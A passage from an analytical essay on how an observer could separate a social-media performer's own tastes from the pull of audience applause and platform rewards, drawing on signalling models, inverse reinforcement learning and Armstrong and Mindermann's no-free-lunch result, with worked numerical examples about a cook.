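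Pooling depends on what people believe would happen if they broke the norm. A worker of type 15 who conforms loses about 20 points for working the wrong hours and 35 because others can't tell them from the other conformists, for a total of −55. If they worked 15 hours and others recognized them as type 15, they would get −31. They conform if they expect others to take them for someone more extreme, such as type 20, which would give them −125. Nobody in this equilibrium works 15 hours, so no record of behavior shows how others would react. An observer could ask the workers what they expect, but even an observer who knew w and all the workers' beliefs could not tell a conformist of type 3 from one of type 19.

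This is worse than the ambiguity in softmax choice, where an observer who knew the weights and the expected responses could work out differences in own utility. The signalling model assumes that people always choose their best option. If the workers sometimes strayed from it, as in softmax choice, those who privately preferred long hours would tend to stray toward long hours, and an observer with a long enough record could distinguish them. An observer can't learn a cook's preferences this way if the cook never departs from what the audience expects.

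Pooling can even group people with opposite tastes. In *A Theory of Hypocrisy*, a working paper that extends Bernheim's model, the types society most despises behave like those it most reveres, while the types in between do not. In *Understanding conformity*, Bernheim and Exley raise the possibility that social influence changes people's tastes as well as their beliefs. If so, a performer's own utility might depend on their past audiences.

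Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, model people who want to look generous and don't want to look greedy. They consider acts such as volunteering or giving blood, and divide the motives much as the three-part reward does. A person increases their contribution a until the cost of a little more equals the benefit:

C′(a) = v + yz + r.

Here C′(a) is the cost of contributing slightly more, v is how much the person values contributing for its own sake, y is the rate of payment, z is how much the person values money, and r is the gain in reputation. Bénabou and Tirole conclude that a person's choice reveals only the sum of the three motives. The reputation term also contains the product of the person's concern for their image and the visibility of the act, so someone who cares a lot about their image but expects few people to notice can behave like someone who cares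 less but expects more people to notice.

Payment makes the act less informative. Suppose people vary equally in how much they value contributing (v) and how much they value money, and the two are unrelated. When someone contributes more than expected at payment rate y, observers attribute a fraction 1/(1 + y²) of the extra motivation to v. Without payment the fraction is 1, so observers who know how much people care about their image can infer v exactly. The fraction falls to a half when y is 1 and to a fifth when y is 2. If people differ in how much they care about their image, more visibility makes the inference less accurate, because an impressive act may come from a desire to look good.

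People who expect others to reason this way may contribute less when someone pays them. Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson, who invited 238 people to join a blood-donor program. Among women, 52% agreed without payment, 30% agreed when offered about $7, and 53% agreed when they could give the money to charity. Men showed no significant drop. In *Doing Good or Doing Well?*, Ariely, Bracha and Meier tested the role of reputation more directly by varying whether others could see people's good deeds. They found that concern for image motivates people to do good and that payment weakens this motive.

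These results undermine the three-part reward's assumption that the audience response stays the same when the platform's reward changes. If the platform stopped rewarding videos, viewers might admire stunts more because they no longer suspected the cook of doing them for money. If the expected response to a stunt then rose from 3 to 4, the cook would post the quiet recipe 62% of the time, not the 73% predicted earlier. Asking the cook about expected responses both before and after the platform's change, rather than only once, would reveal this shift.

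### Posting opinions for popularity

Some users post opinions they don't hold because they expect more likes for them. Kanik and Hakobyan (2024), in *Strategic Expression, Popularity Traps, and Welfare in Social Media*, which they revised in March 2026, model this choice with separate weights for popularity and authentic opinion. Each user has a fixed opinion and posts one that may differ from it. Followers like a post only if it matches their own opinion. If N is the number of followers who hold the posted opinion, the payoff from the post is

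N × (p + q) for the user's own opinion, and N × (p − dx) for any other.

Here p is the weight on popularity, q is the extra value of seeing one's own opinion succeed, d is the penalty for promoting a different opinion, and x is the distance between the two opinions.

Kanik and Hakobyan use the values p = 2 and q = d = x = 1 in an example. With these values, suppose a user with a neutral opinion has 100 followers, of whom 10 are neutral and 45 are on each side of a political dispute. A neutral post gets 10 likes and is worth 10 × 3 = 30 to the user, while a partisan post gets 45 likes and is worth 45 × 1 = 45. The user therefore posts a partisan opinion, and an observer who sees only the post can't tell this user from a true partisan. If 20 followers were neutral and 40 were on each side, the neutral post would be worth 60 and the partisan one 40, so the user would post sincerely. When all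 neutral users post partisan opinions, neutral posts disappear from the platform. Kanik and Hakobyan call this a "popularity trap" when it leaves those users worse off than if everyone had been sincere.

Weights and beliefs about the audience are hard to separate here too. The neutral user in the example posts a partisan opinion when one side outnumbers the neutral followers by more than 3 to 1. Lowering the weight p to 1.5 raises that threshold to 5 to 1. A user with this lower weight who wrongly believes the ratio is 6 to 1 therefore posts the same opinion as a user with the higher weight who correctly believes it is 4.5 to 1. The model assumes that users know how many of their followers hold each opinion, or at least have beliefs that match the population. Measuring those beliefs would help, but a single post would still show only which side of the threshold the user is on.

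Beliefs about the platform also matter. Suppose the algorithm shows each post only to people who agree with it, and to no more than 5 of them. The neutral user with 10 like-minded people on the platform now gets 5 likes for either kind of post, so a sincere one is better. If the limit is 60, the partisan post is better again. An observer who didn't know what limit the user assumed could mistake a change in the algorithm for a change in the user's opinion.

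The model multiplies the weight on authentic opinion by the number of likes, so the weight doesn't measure the user's own utility. With no audience, every opinion is worth zero to the user. The model separates a desire for likes from a desire to see one's own views get likes, but it leaves out what a person would say without an audience.

In this model, users like only what they agree with, so their likes are more informative than their posts. An observer could therefore look at what the cook likes instead of what the cook films. This works only if liking isn't itself a performance, and a cook whose followers can see those likes may choose them as carefully as the videos.

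### How people divide an act among its causes

People often make such inferences about one another. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026) studied these inferences in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, which reports six experiments with 1,554 participants. In a typical story, two people at a food truck bite from the same burrito, fetch a knife to divide it, or leave without eating. The researchers modeled the pair's choice as a balance among desire for the food, effort, and the discomfort of close contact. Intimacy reduces the discomfort, so close friends mind sharing a burrito less than coworkers do.

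Participants adjusted their judgments for other possible causes of sharing. When they knew two people had a formal relationship, they took sharing as stronger evidence that the pair wanted the food. When they had to infer the relationship, they took sharing as weaker evidence of intimacy if the pair were very hungry or the knife was far away. The model's predictions correlated with average judgments at about 0.99, for food sharing and for other kinds of closeness, such as sharing a bed or confiding a secret.

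This shows that people can use one motive to discount another, but the experiments made it much easier by always telling participants either how much the pair wanted the food or how close they were, so they only had to infer the other. Some participants also inferred how much effort was involved, but one act can't determine two unknowns, so their answers must have depended partly on prior expectations. The high correlations measure agreement with human judgment rather than accuracy, since the characters in a story have no real desires to check against, and people may share systematic errors. Patel and Cartwright review evidence that observers attribute others' behavior to their preferences and underestimate social pressure. An observer who does this would assume that a performer does stunts because they personally like them.

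The model also treats the pair as a single agent with shared knowledge. Chen, Thomas and colleagues note that separate beliefs may be needed to explain cases where the two people expect different things, such as when one takes part reluctantly. Separate beliefs would certainly be needed for a cook and thousands of strangers, who share little knowledge about what a flaming pan means.

### Estimating the wish to make an impression

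Some researchers have estimated separate weights for motives that include how a person wants to appear. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, studied what people say about a friend's bad poem. In their model, a speaker chooses words by softmax, with a total utility of

ω₁ × information + ω₂ × kindness + ω₃ × self-presentation − cost of extra words.

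Information is high if the listener can work out what the speaker really thinks of the poem. Kindness is high if the words imply that the poem is good. Self-presentation is high if the listener concludes that the speaker has a particular balance of honesty and kindness. The model calculates self-presentation by simulating a listener who uses inverse planning to infer both the poem's quality and the speaker's motives.

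The researchers asked 202 people to predict what a character, Ann, would say about work she had rated from zero to three hearts. They told participants whether Ann wanted to be informative, kind or both, and offered eight answers, from "It was terrible" to "It wasn't amazing". When Ann wanted to be both informative and kind about bad work, participants often chose answers such as "It wasn't terrible". Only the model with all three motives reproduced this preference. It explained 97% of the variation in responses, compared with 92% for the model without self-presentation. It was also strongly favored in a comparison that penalizes extra flexibility.

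For a speaker with both goals, the estimated weights were 0.36 for information, 0.11 for kindness and 0.54 for self-presentation. When the researchers left self-presentation out of the model, the weight on kindness rose to 0.46. An observer using this smaller model would conclude that Ann cares a lot about Bob's feelings, when most of that apparent concern may be a wish to look considerate.

The experiment provided most of the information that would be missing for a real performer. Participants knew Ann's true opinion and her goals, and a separate group of 51 people had judged what each phrase literally means. The researchers still had to assume what Ann thinks the listener expects. They assumed the listener initially leans toward neither honest nor kind speakers, but a speaker facing a more suspicious listener might need different weights to produce the same words. Measuring those expectations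 would make the estimates more secure. Self-presentation also had a weight of 0.62 when Ann's only stated goal was to be informative. Yoon and colleagues suggest that managing the listener's inferences was integral to participants' decisions in this task, but the weight may also partly reflect errors in the model of the listener. Because participants were predicting Ann's words, the weights describe how they think a speaker behaves, which may differ from how they speak themselves.

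In *Taking others for granted*, Btesh, Lagnado and Gerstenberg made the audience's beliefs visible. In their game, 99 participants had to get to a work meeting while a computer-controlled character wanted them to deliver an item on the way. A face showed how much the character trusted them, and participants had learned from earlier rounds whether it changed its mind easily. They could take a long road that proved they had delivered the item, a short road that proved they hadn't, or a middle road that left the character unable to tell whether they had.

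Participants delivered the item 50% of the time when trust was already high, but 79% when it was medium and 77% when it was low. They also delivered less often to characters who rarely changed their minds, and put punctuality first much more often when the character was absent. Concern for the character alone can't easily explain this pattern, because the item was worth the same to the character in every case. A model with self-interest and concern for the character explained 25% of the variation in choices, and adding a wish to appear caring raised this to 62%.

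The middle road helps separate real concern from a wish to appear caring. Participants who took it could deliver the item and be later for work, or skip the delivery and arrive sooner. The character would see the same thing either way, so a wish to impress the character can't explain why anyone chose to deliver. The closest equivalent for a cook would be effort no viewer could detect, such as making stock from scratch for a video that shows only the finished soup.

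Even in this game, weights and beliefs were hard to separate. Someone may ignore a character's opinion because they don't care about it or because they think they can't change it. Btesh and colleagues estimated both the weight on appearances and the character's perceived stubbornness from the same choices. The model explained 76% of the variation for half of the participants but only 22% for the other half, who responded more to stubbornness. The researchers also asked participants to predict how their choices would change the character's trust, and such predictions could help estimate the belief term in the product. The weights would still depend on the researchers' scores, from 0 to 3, for how well each of the four options served the participant's own interests. For a cook, those scores correspond to the cook's own utility, which is what the observer is trying to find.

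## Whether caring about an audience is a goal or a bias

The arguments so far rest on a planner fixed in advance, usually as softmax choice. A real observer has to infer the planner along with the reward. Even an observer who knows exactly how strongly the cook responds to viewers still has to work out whether that response is part of what the cook wants or a bias that leads the cook away from it.

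### Every reward fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R) of planner and reward. A pair is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π. They assume the observer knows π perfectly and ask what π implies about R. To keep the proofs simple, they also assume that the person always does the same thing in the same situation.

The theorem that every reward is compatible with every policy π has a one-line proof, since a planner can ignore the reward and always return π. Suppose a cook always posts stunts on the public feed and always makes quiet recipes at home. An observer can attribute to this cook a love of stunts, a hatred of food or an interest in stamps, and make any of them fit the behavior by assuming a planner that produces stunts in public and recipes at home.

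That planner is absurd, but simple pairs can be absurd too. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" ones:

- The reward is zero for everything, and the planner returns π regardless. The cook wants nothing and acts by rote.
- The reward is 1 for whatever the cook does in each situation and 0 for anything else, and the planner is greedy. The cook wants exactly what they do.
- The reward is −1 for whatever the cook does and 0 for anything else, and the planner is anti-greedy. Everything the cook does is a mistake.

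A sensible account of a person's behavior also has a negated version that fits equally well. For any compatible pair (p, R), we can define a planner −p that responds to each reward as p would respond to its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so the pair (−p, −R) produces the same behavior. For the cook from the earlier examples, the negated rewards are −3 for the quiet recipe and −3.5 for the stunt, and the negated planner chooses each act with probability proportional to the exponential of minus its reward. This cook also posts the stunt 62% of the time, but dislikes it more than the quiet recipe and errs toward what they dislike.

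### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every compatible pair must reproduce the policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. The degenerate pairs come close to this limit because each needs only the policy's program and a few extra lines, such as an instruction to return 1 if the policy would choose a given act.

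A sensible pair probably needs a longer description than the degenerate pairs, because it contains information about the person's mistakes. Given a reward and a policy, one can calculate how far each act falls short of the best one available. This shortfall is the same in every situation in the degenerate pairs, but it varies in a sensible account of the cook, who might underestimate how long editing takes or give too much weight to last night's comments. Unless a short program can compute these shortfalls from the policy, the sensible pair's description is longer.

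This step is less secure than the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann must assume that the shortfalls remain complicated even for someone who knows the policy. If brains produce behavior by calculating from stored wants, the shortest program for the policy might contain those wants, and the sensible pair would be among the simplest. Its negation would still be only a couple of minus signs longer, so simplicity would give little reason to reject the negated pair.

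Other measures of simplicity don't help much. The degenerate pairs also do well on measures that count running time, though two of them need an extra assumption about how the planner reads the reward. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but Armstrong and Mindermann show how to build a replacement that meets this requirement, using the first degenerate pair in some situations and the second in the rest.

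### How badly an assistant could do

The damage from a wrong reward depends on what someone does with it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the damage as regret, the difference between the most reward a person could have received and the reward they received.

Suppose an assistant program has to buy a cook either vegetables or lighter fluid, and the cook might value each at anything from −1 to 1. If the program always buys vegetables, the worst case is that the cook values them at −1 and lighter fluid at 1. Its regret is then 2, the highest possible. If the program flips a coin instead, its average regret is never more than 1.

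The theorem is that, in any environment, no policy can guarantee a worst-case regret below half of the largest regret that any policy could have. To see why, take the reward R for which the best and worst attainable totals are furthest apart. A policy that collects less than the midpoint loses at least half the gap if the true reward is R, and one that collects more loses at least half the gap if it is −R. Because every reward is compatible with the cook's behavior, even a complete record of the cook's life can't improve this guarantee.

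The bound covers perverse rewards that nobody would take seriously, and common sense is enough to choose between vegetables and lighter fluid. Common sense helps less in deciding whether caring about applause is a goal or a bias, because both accounts are believable.

### Two accounts of the same cook

Armstrong and Mindermann do not discuss performers, but their framework applies to them easily. On one account, applause and reach are goals. The cook's reward is u + αm + κg, and the planner is softmax choice. On the other, they are biases. The cook's reward is u alone, and the planner is pulled toward popular acts:

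π(a) ∝ exp(R(a) + αm(a) + κg(a)), with R = u.

Both cooks post stunts 62% of the time on the feed, 27% if only viewers respond, 38% if only the platform responds, and 12% off camera. Observing them in other settings cannot distinguish them either, because the exponent is the same on both accounts whatever viewers and the platform do.

Which posts are good for a cook depends on whether applause and reach are goals or biases. If they are goals, a stunt on the feed gives the cook 3.5 points and a quiet recipe gives 3, so the stunt is the better choice. If they are biases, the stunt gives 0 and the quiet recipe gives 2, so each stunt leaves the cook 2 points worse off than a quiet recipe would. A program that helps the cook decide what to post should suggest stunts in the first case and quiet recipes in the second.

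Many intermediate accounts fit too. Let θ be the share of the cook's response to viewers and the platform that belongs to the cook's goals. The reward is then u + θ(αm + κg), and the planner adds the remaining (1 − θ)(αm + κg). The two sum to u + αm + κg, so behavior is the same for every θ between 0 and 1. An experiment that hides like counts could help measure α, but it would leave θ undetermined.

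Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated how much this can matter, using people who watch videos rather than make them. Each simulated viewer had five preferences, such as for a genre, and five irrational susceptibilities, such as to cliffhangers. The probability of finishing a video was

exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²),

where Δ_R measures how badly the video matched the viewer's preferences and Δ_p how badly it matched the susceptibilities. The formula treats the two alike, so a record of finished videos would look the same if someone swapped the labels. A recommender that knew everything about the viewers and tried only to get videos finished succeeded about 77% of the time, but left viewers about 2.4 points worse off than if they had done something else. One that served their preferences succeeded only 46% of the time and left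 them about 3 points better off. The researchers could calculate these benefits only because they had decided in advance which features were preferences.

Examining how the performer reasons might help distinguish a goal from a bias. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice calling in a poker game against Bob. She may want to win his money and think from the cards that her hand is better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think from his confidence that his hand is better. Someone who could read her reasoning as a program would know which, if the parts of the program mean what they seem to mean. Reading a brain requires the same kind of interpretation. A scan might show that the cook's brain calculates expected applause before choosing a video, but we would expect that whether caring about applause is a goal or a bias.

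### Likes as reinforcement

Both accounts assume that the cook looks ahead to how people will respond, but perhaps the cook doesn't. Likes might reinforce posting the way food reinforces lever-pressing in a rat, so that past likes make the next stunt more likely whatever the cook now expects from it.

In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) tested whether likes work as rewards in this sense. They analyzed just over a million posts by 4,168 people. About half were Instagram users who had taken part in a photography contest. The others posted pictures on forums about men's fashion, women's fashion or gardening, where people have less reason to post for money.

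The researchers studied the time between posts. Laboratory animals respond faster when rewards come at a higher average rate, since each pause then costs them more. If likes are rewards, people should wait less between posts when likes are plentiful. In the researchers' model, each post gives a net result of

δ = L − C/τ − R̄τ,

where L is the reward from likes, τ is the wait before the post, C is the person's sensitivity to effort, and R̄ is a running estimate of the average net reward. The C/τ term penalizes posting in quick succession, and the R̄τ term penalizes waiting. If the person waited longer than last time and δ is negative, the model shortens the typical wait. If δ is positive, it lengthens it. The model also uses δ to update R̄, and a higher R̄ shortens the next wait directly.

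This model explained the timing of posts better than one without learning for about 70% of the Instagram users. They waited about 18% less time between posts, a difference of 8 hours, when the estimated reward rate was high than when it was low. On the forums, the difference was 8% for men's fashion, 16% for women's fashion and 18% for gardening. People varied a lot, and likes had little effect on one of the four groups the researchers identified.

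Records like these can't rule out other causes, such as a holiday that gives someone both better pictures and more time to post. Lindström and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes as often as they wanted for 25 minutes. The researchers gave each post 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other, made the likes appear to come from other participants, and varied which half came first. People waited about 11% longer between posts when likes were scarce.

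This is good evidence that likes affect how often people post, but it doesn't show why. Lindström and colleagues assume that likes are rewarding and that people adjust their timing to get more of them. Someone who wants likes and is learning how to get them would fit this model as well as someone who posts from habit. They also say that their results do not exclude other motives, such as self-expression. Because they modeled when people post rather than what they post, the study can't show that likes lead a cook from recipes to stunts.

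*A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* notes that researchers have counted "rewards received" in different ways, such as the likes on the last post or the average over the previous day. It is hard to know which of the resulting patterns a real learning process would produce.

*Youths’ sensitivity to social media feedback* reports that adolescents on Instagram had a higher learning rate than adults, meaning that they adjusted their posting more in response to likes, while their sensitivity to effort was about the same. In an experiment with memes, adolescents also felt worse than adults did after a drop in likes. This suggests that likes matter to them, but people can feel worse without something that isn't one of their goals, as smokers do without cigarettes.

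A pure habit would lead to different behavior than a goal or a forward-looking bias when circumstances change. Consider a case in which viewers and the platform stop responding to the cook's videos, and the cook knows it. If applause and reach are goals or forward-looking biases, the share of stunts drops from 62% to 12% at once. If the cook's pull toward stunts is a habit, worth 2.5 points at first and fading by a tenth with each video, the cook still chooses stunts about 24% of the time after ten videos and 13% after thirty. An observer who stopped watching too early would mistake the remaining habit for private taste.

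Finding that a behavior is habitual would not settle whether applause is a goal. A pianist's fingering is a habit that serves a goal, and the cook may have developed the habit of making stunts because they wanted applause. Habits that are still forming also cause a technical problem. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for inferring rewards from flawed behavior assume a fixed policy, but the policy of someone who is still learning from likes changes.

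### Hard cases for own utility

The working definition bases own utility, u, on how the performer would rank the acts if nobody watched, so u excludes the audience. But the performer may want more than u includes.

A comedian may not care which joke they tell to an empty room. By the working definition, all the jokes then have the same own utility, and everything the comedian does on stage comes from αm. An observer who equated u with the comedian's goals would conclude that they have none in comedy. It is more natural to say that the comedian's goal is to make people laugh, but own utility is defined by what they would choose without an audience, when they can't pursue that goal. Counting laughter as part of own utility would solve this problem, but the same approach would wrongly count a cook's concern for comments as a goal even if the cook wishes they could stop reading them.

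Years of feedback can also change what a performer likes. *Audience in the Loop* (2026) describes how makers of micro-dramas, short serials for social media, use feedback at every stage. They consult charts of trending dramas while planning, evaluate scripts with platform data, and meet regularly to turn viewers' reactions into new topics. Someone who works this way for long enough may come to like what viewers like.

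Suppose the cook preferred quiet recipes to stunts by 2 points before posting any videos, but prefers them by only half a point now, ten years later. With no audience, the cook would have chosen stunts 12% of the time then and would choose them 38% of the time now. The cook's own utility therefore depends on whether "if nobody watched" means that the audience leaves tomorrow or that it never came.

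*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) objects that inverse reinforcement learning assumes a fixed reward, and so can't explain why someone's preference might change from rock to electronic music. It proposes that people instead learn patterns of behavior from their social surroundings, and that different early experiences can lead to different but equally consistent preferences. If so, the cook had no original taste independent of other people. An observer can meet part of the objection by letting u change over time, but must then decide which version of u counts.

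Armstrong and Mindermann offer a way to describe such a change. When an outside influence, such as a manipulative advertisement, alters someone's behavior, the new behavior is compatible with a rational person who has a new reward, but also with a person who has the old reward and a planner that no longer serves it. On the second account, the influence has "overridden" the person's reward, because the person now behaves in ways that lead to high regret under the old reward. The effect of ten years of likes on a performer could fit either description. This definition of overriding lacks a natural baseline, since even failing to make someone perfectly rational counts as overriding their reward.

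The answer seems clearer when the performer has regrets. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) mentions a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's behavior well and still be wrong about what they value. A cook who chases views and wishes they didn't seems similar, and the working definition handles this case well because it leaves the unwanted pull out of u. But hindsight can be biased too, since a cook who regrets the stunts a year later may have forgotten how much they enjoyed the applause.

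### Shared judgments about irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann respond to their result by adding normative assumptions that favor one compatible pair over another. These assumptions can't come from observation, because the pairs predict the same behavior.

In one example, a contestant at a spelling bee misspells "normative", curses, calls themselves an idiot and blushes. By the theorem, none of this reveals what the contestant wanted, since cursing and blushing are just more behavior. People watching would still conclude that the contestant wanted to spell the word correctly, because they assume that shame and regret are signs that someone acted against their own goals. An assistant could use the same assumption, but it shouldn't simply try to minimize shame, because it could do that by keeping people away from spelling bees.

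Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions will help a great deal, because people often agree about which behavior is irrational. Gorman and Armstrong describe several kinds, but think a complete list would be too complex to write by hand. Some assumptions rank a person's preferences, for example by putting moral values above tastes. Others concern what the person would like to be, such as free of unconscious prejudice. Assumptions can also conflict. The regretful cook's stunts look like a mistake if regret is a sign of error, but not if wanting other people's approval is an ordinary human goal.

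Evans and colleagues tested whether people make such judgments consistently. They modeled temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1, a stunt brings the cook applause worth 3 tonight, and a quiet recipe brings satisfaction worth 5 tomorrow. Tonight the satisfaction is worth only 5/2 = 2.5, so the cook posts the stunt. A week earlier, the applause was worth 3/8 = 0.38 and the satisfaction 5/9 = 0.56, so the cook planned to post the quiet recipe. An observer who knows about the plan can explain the stunt as a temptation. That explanation treats the plan as a better guide to the cook's goals than the post, although people also make worthy plans they never much wanted to carry out.

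In the experiments, people watched a character walk around a map with a vegetarian cafe and two donut stores. In one episode, the character headed for the cafe but went into a donut store on the way. Viewers who had already seen the character choose the cafe twice gave their highest ratings to the explanation that the character had given in to temptation. In another experiment, 50 people saw the character choose donuts twice and the cafe once, taking a detour to the cafe that avoided a donut store. About 54% inferred that the character preferred the cafe, and the model gave this a probability of 59%.

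So people look beyond what someone chooses most often. But 54%, with a margin of error of 7 points, is close to an even split, and opinions about applause may be just as divided. Armstrong and Mindermann add that the model could infer preferences only because it was limited to six planners, none of them anti-rational. Choosing those six was itself a normative assumption, though a reasonable one.

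### Learning biases from data

An observer could try to learn the biases instead of choosing them in advance. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to imitate a person's planner, then searched for the reward that would make this planner reproduce the person's behavior. This is impossible without assumptions, so they assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the observer knows the person's reward in some tasks or that the person plans close to optimally.

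The researchers tested the method on 12 kinds of simulated agent that moved around a grid. Some looked only a few steps ahead, some misjudged risks, and some gave in to nearby temptations. The researchers scored the method by the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner could collect using the inferred reward.

| Method | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume that the agent plans optimally | 67.0% |
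| Assume softmax choice | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner, starting from near-optimal planning | 86.4% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn the planner and reward together from scratch | 2.6% |

Learning from scratch recovered almost nothing of value, consistent with the impossibility result. Yet for agents that planned optimally, it predicted 72% of moves on new grids, compared with 64% for the version that started from near-optimal planning. Accurate prediction was therefore not evidence that the method had found what the agents wanted.

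When the agent planned optimally, even the successful learned planners recovered only about 87% of the maximum reward, while a method with an exact model of planning recovered 98%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. Better networks could reduce the loss, but they wouldn't remove the need for assumptions.

Neither further assumption settles the cook's case. If the observer assumes near-optimal planning, applause has to count as a goal, because a cook who wanted only u would be choosing the worse video 62% of the time on the feed, which is not near-optimal. Knowing the reward in some tasks could help if those tasks had an audience. Suppose a school hires the cook to film the clearest possible lesson on making soup, and the cook adds a flaming pan. The observer could call this a bias and correct for it in the cook's other videos, but would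 first have to know that the cook wanted only to be clear, and not also to impress the students.

A bias that the observer understands can make behavior more informative. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a dangerous hole whichever reward they prefer, so their path reveals nothing about their preferences. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward they like better. Similarly, a cook who wrongly thinks stunts are safe might reveal a taste for them that a cautious cook's behavior would not show, but only to an observer who knows about the mistake.

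### Asking people what they endorse

An observer could also ask the cook. The most useful question is about the wish for applause rather than any particular video: if you could stop caring about views, with everything else unchanged, would you? The comedian would probably say no, which suggests that θ is close to 1. The cook who regrets chasing views would say yes, which suggests that θ is close to 0.

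This assumes that what people endorse on reflection is a better guide to their goals than what they do. The theorem doesn't support that assumption, because it treats a person's answer about what they endorse as another act, which some planner could produce from any reward. The assumption is still attractive because it leaves the decision to the person concerned and doesn't require agreement on whether wanting applause is a weakness.

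It also assumes that the answer is honest. Gorman and Armstrong warn that people often don't state what they really want. They give the example of Netflix, which began with users' ratings and later found engagement more useful for its business. But a company can profit from habits its users would rather not have, so this doesn't show that engagement is closer to what users want. For performers, the greater danger is that the answer is itself a performance. A cook who says in a video that he doesn't care about view counts has an audience to impress, which he wouldn't have if he were answering a private questionnaire.

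Asking performers works least well when their tastes have changed. After ten years of feedback, the cook may sincerely endorse stunts, but by standards that the feedback helped form. Before the first video, the cook might have rejected them just as sincerely. An observer who had both answers would still have to decide which one reflects the cook's own goals.

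## Assumptions and changes of setting that separate the motives

How strongly applause and reach affect the cook's choices is a factual question, though whether a wish for applause counts as a goal or a bias is partly a matter of judgment. Recordings from one public feed can't show how strong these effects are, because a change in the cook's own utility can offset any change in the weights on applause and reach. An observer who assumes softmax choice can learn more about the weights by watching the same cook in several settings with different audiences and platform rules.

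### Three settings and two subtractions

Suppose the cook chooses between the quiet recipe and the stunt in three settings: off camera, in videos only friends can see, and on the public feed. Friends respond as the public would, but the platform does not reward friends-only videos. The observer has unlimited recordings from all three.

| Setting | Motives at work | Stunts | Log-odds of the stunt |
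|---|---|---|---|
| Off camera | Own utility | 12% | −2 |
| Friends only | Own utility, audience | 27% | −1 |
| Public feed | Own utility, audience, platform | 62% | 0.5 |

Off camera, only own utility affects the choice, so the log-odds of −2 are the stunt's private disadvantage. Letting friends watch adds the audience's part:

αΔm = −1 − (−2) = 1.

The cook expects viewers to favor the stunt by 2 points, so α is 0.5. Moving to the public feed adds the platform's part:

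κΔg = 0.5 − (−1) = 1.5.

The platform favors the stunt by 3 points, so κ is also 0.5.

The observer needs the off-camera recordings to find α. The crowd-pleaser, who cares about viewers twice as much as the real cook and dislikes stunts more, posts stunts 62% of the time on the feed and 27% of the time among friends, the same rates as the real cook. They differ only off camera, where the crowd-pleaser does stunts 5% of the time and the real cook 12%. From the public feed and the posts among friends alone, an observer could work out κ, but a higher α could still be offset by a lower own utility for stunts.

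An observer with only 100 recorded choices in each setting would estimate α with a standard error of about 0.19 and κ with a standard error of about 0.10. The 95% interval for α would then run from about 0.13 to 0.87, so the observer could conclude that viewers matter to this cook but would remain very unsure how much.

### What the subtractions assume

Each subtraction assumes that only one motive changes between two settings. Own utility, the two weights and the noise in the cook's choices must stay the same, and the observer must know what response and reward the cook expects. The next table shows the result when one of these assumptions fails among friends but the observer still uses the same calculation. On the public feed, both true weights are still 0.5.

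| What is different among friends | Stunts among friends | Estimated α | Estimated κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The cook cares twice as much about friends' reactions | 50% | 1 | 0.17 |
| The cook's choices are twice as noisy | 38% | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| The cook expects friends to favor the stunt by only 1 point | 18% | 0.25 | 0.67 |

The friends-only log-odds appear in both subtractions with opposite signs, so any mistake about friends that raises one weight lowers the other. An observer could avoid relying on the friends-only setting by finding one where strangers watch but the platform gives no reward.

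Researchers usually set noise to 1 by convention, as van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) do in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, so it is easy to overlook. The convention is harmless within one setting, but a cook may choose less carefully for friends than for the public. An observer can check this with two acts that viewers and the platform treat alike, such as making lentil soup and making tomato soup. If the log-odds of lentil over tomato are 1 off camera and 0.5 among friends, and the cook's taste in soup hasn't changed, the noise has doubled. The observer can correct for this by doubling the friends-only log-odds of the stunt.

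Even without knowing how large a response or reward the cook expects, the observer can still find how much each motive contributes, as long as the cook expects the same response from friends and strangers. The subtractions still split the stunt's advantage of 0.5 into −2 from own utility, 1 from the audience and 1.5 from the platform. The observer needs the expected amounts only to turn these contributions into weights, which are necessary for predicting what the cook would do if viewers or the platform changed how strongly they favored stunts.

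The assumption about the performer's own utility is the hardest to check, because their tastes may differ off camera for reasons unrelated to viewers.

Three log-odds always yield values for three unknowns, even when an assumption is false. A fourth setting can test the assumptions. Suppose the platform rewards videos as usual but hides all viewers' reactions from the cook. The log-odds of the stunt should then be −2 + 1.5 = −0.5, so the cook should post stunts 38% of the time. If the cook posts them only 27% of the time, an assumption is wrong. Perhaps this cook enjoys reach less without applause, which a sum of three separate parts doesn't allow.

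### Counting acts and settings

With k acts and n settings, the observer gets n(k − 1) independent log-odds. The unknowns are k − 1 differences in own utility and two weights. There are enough equations when

(n − 1)(k − 1) ≥ 2.

Two acts therefore need three settings, while three acts can manage with two.

Suppose the observer sees the cook only off camera and on the public feed, but the cook also makes taste tests. Their own utility is 1, viewers like them as much as stunts, and the platform rewards them no more than quiet recipes. Compared with the quiet recipe, the log-odds of a taste test rise from −1 off camera to 0 on the feed, and those of a stunt rise from −2 to 0.5. Own utility cancels when the observer subtracts, which leaves

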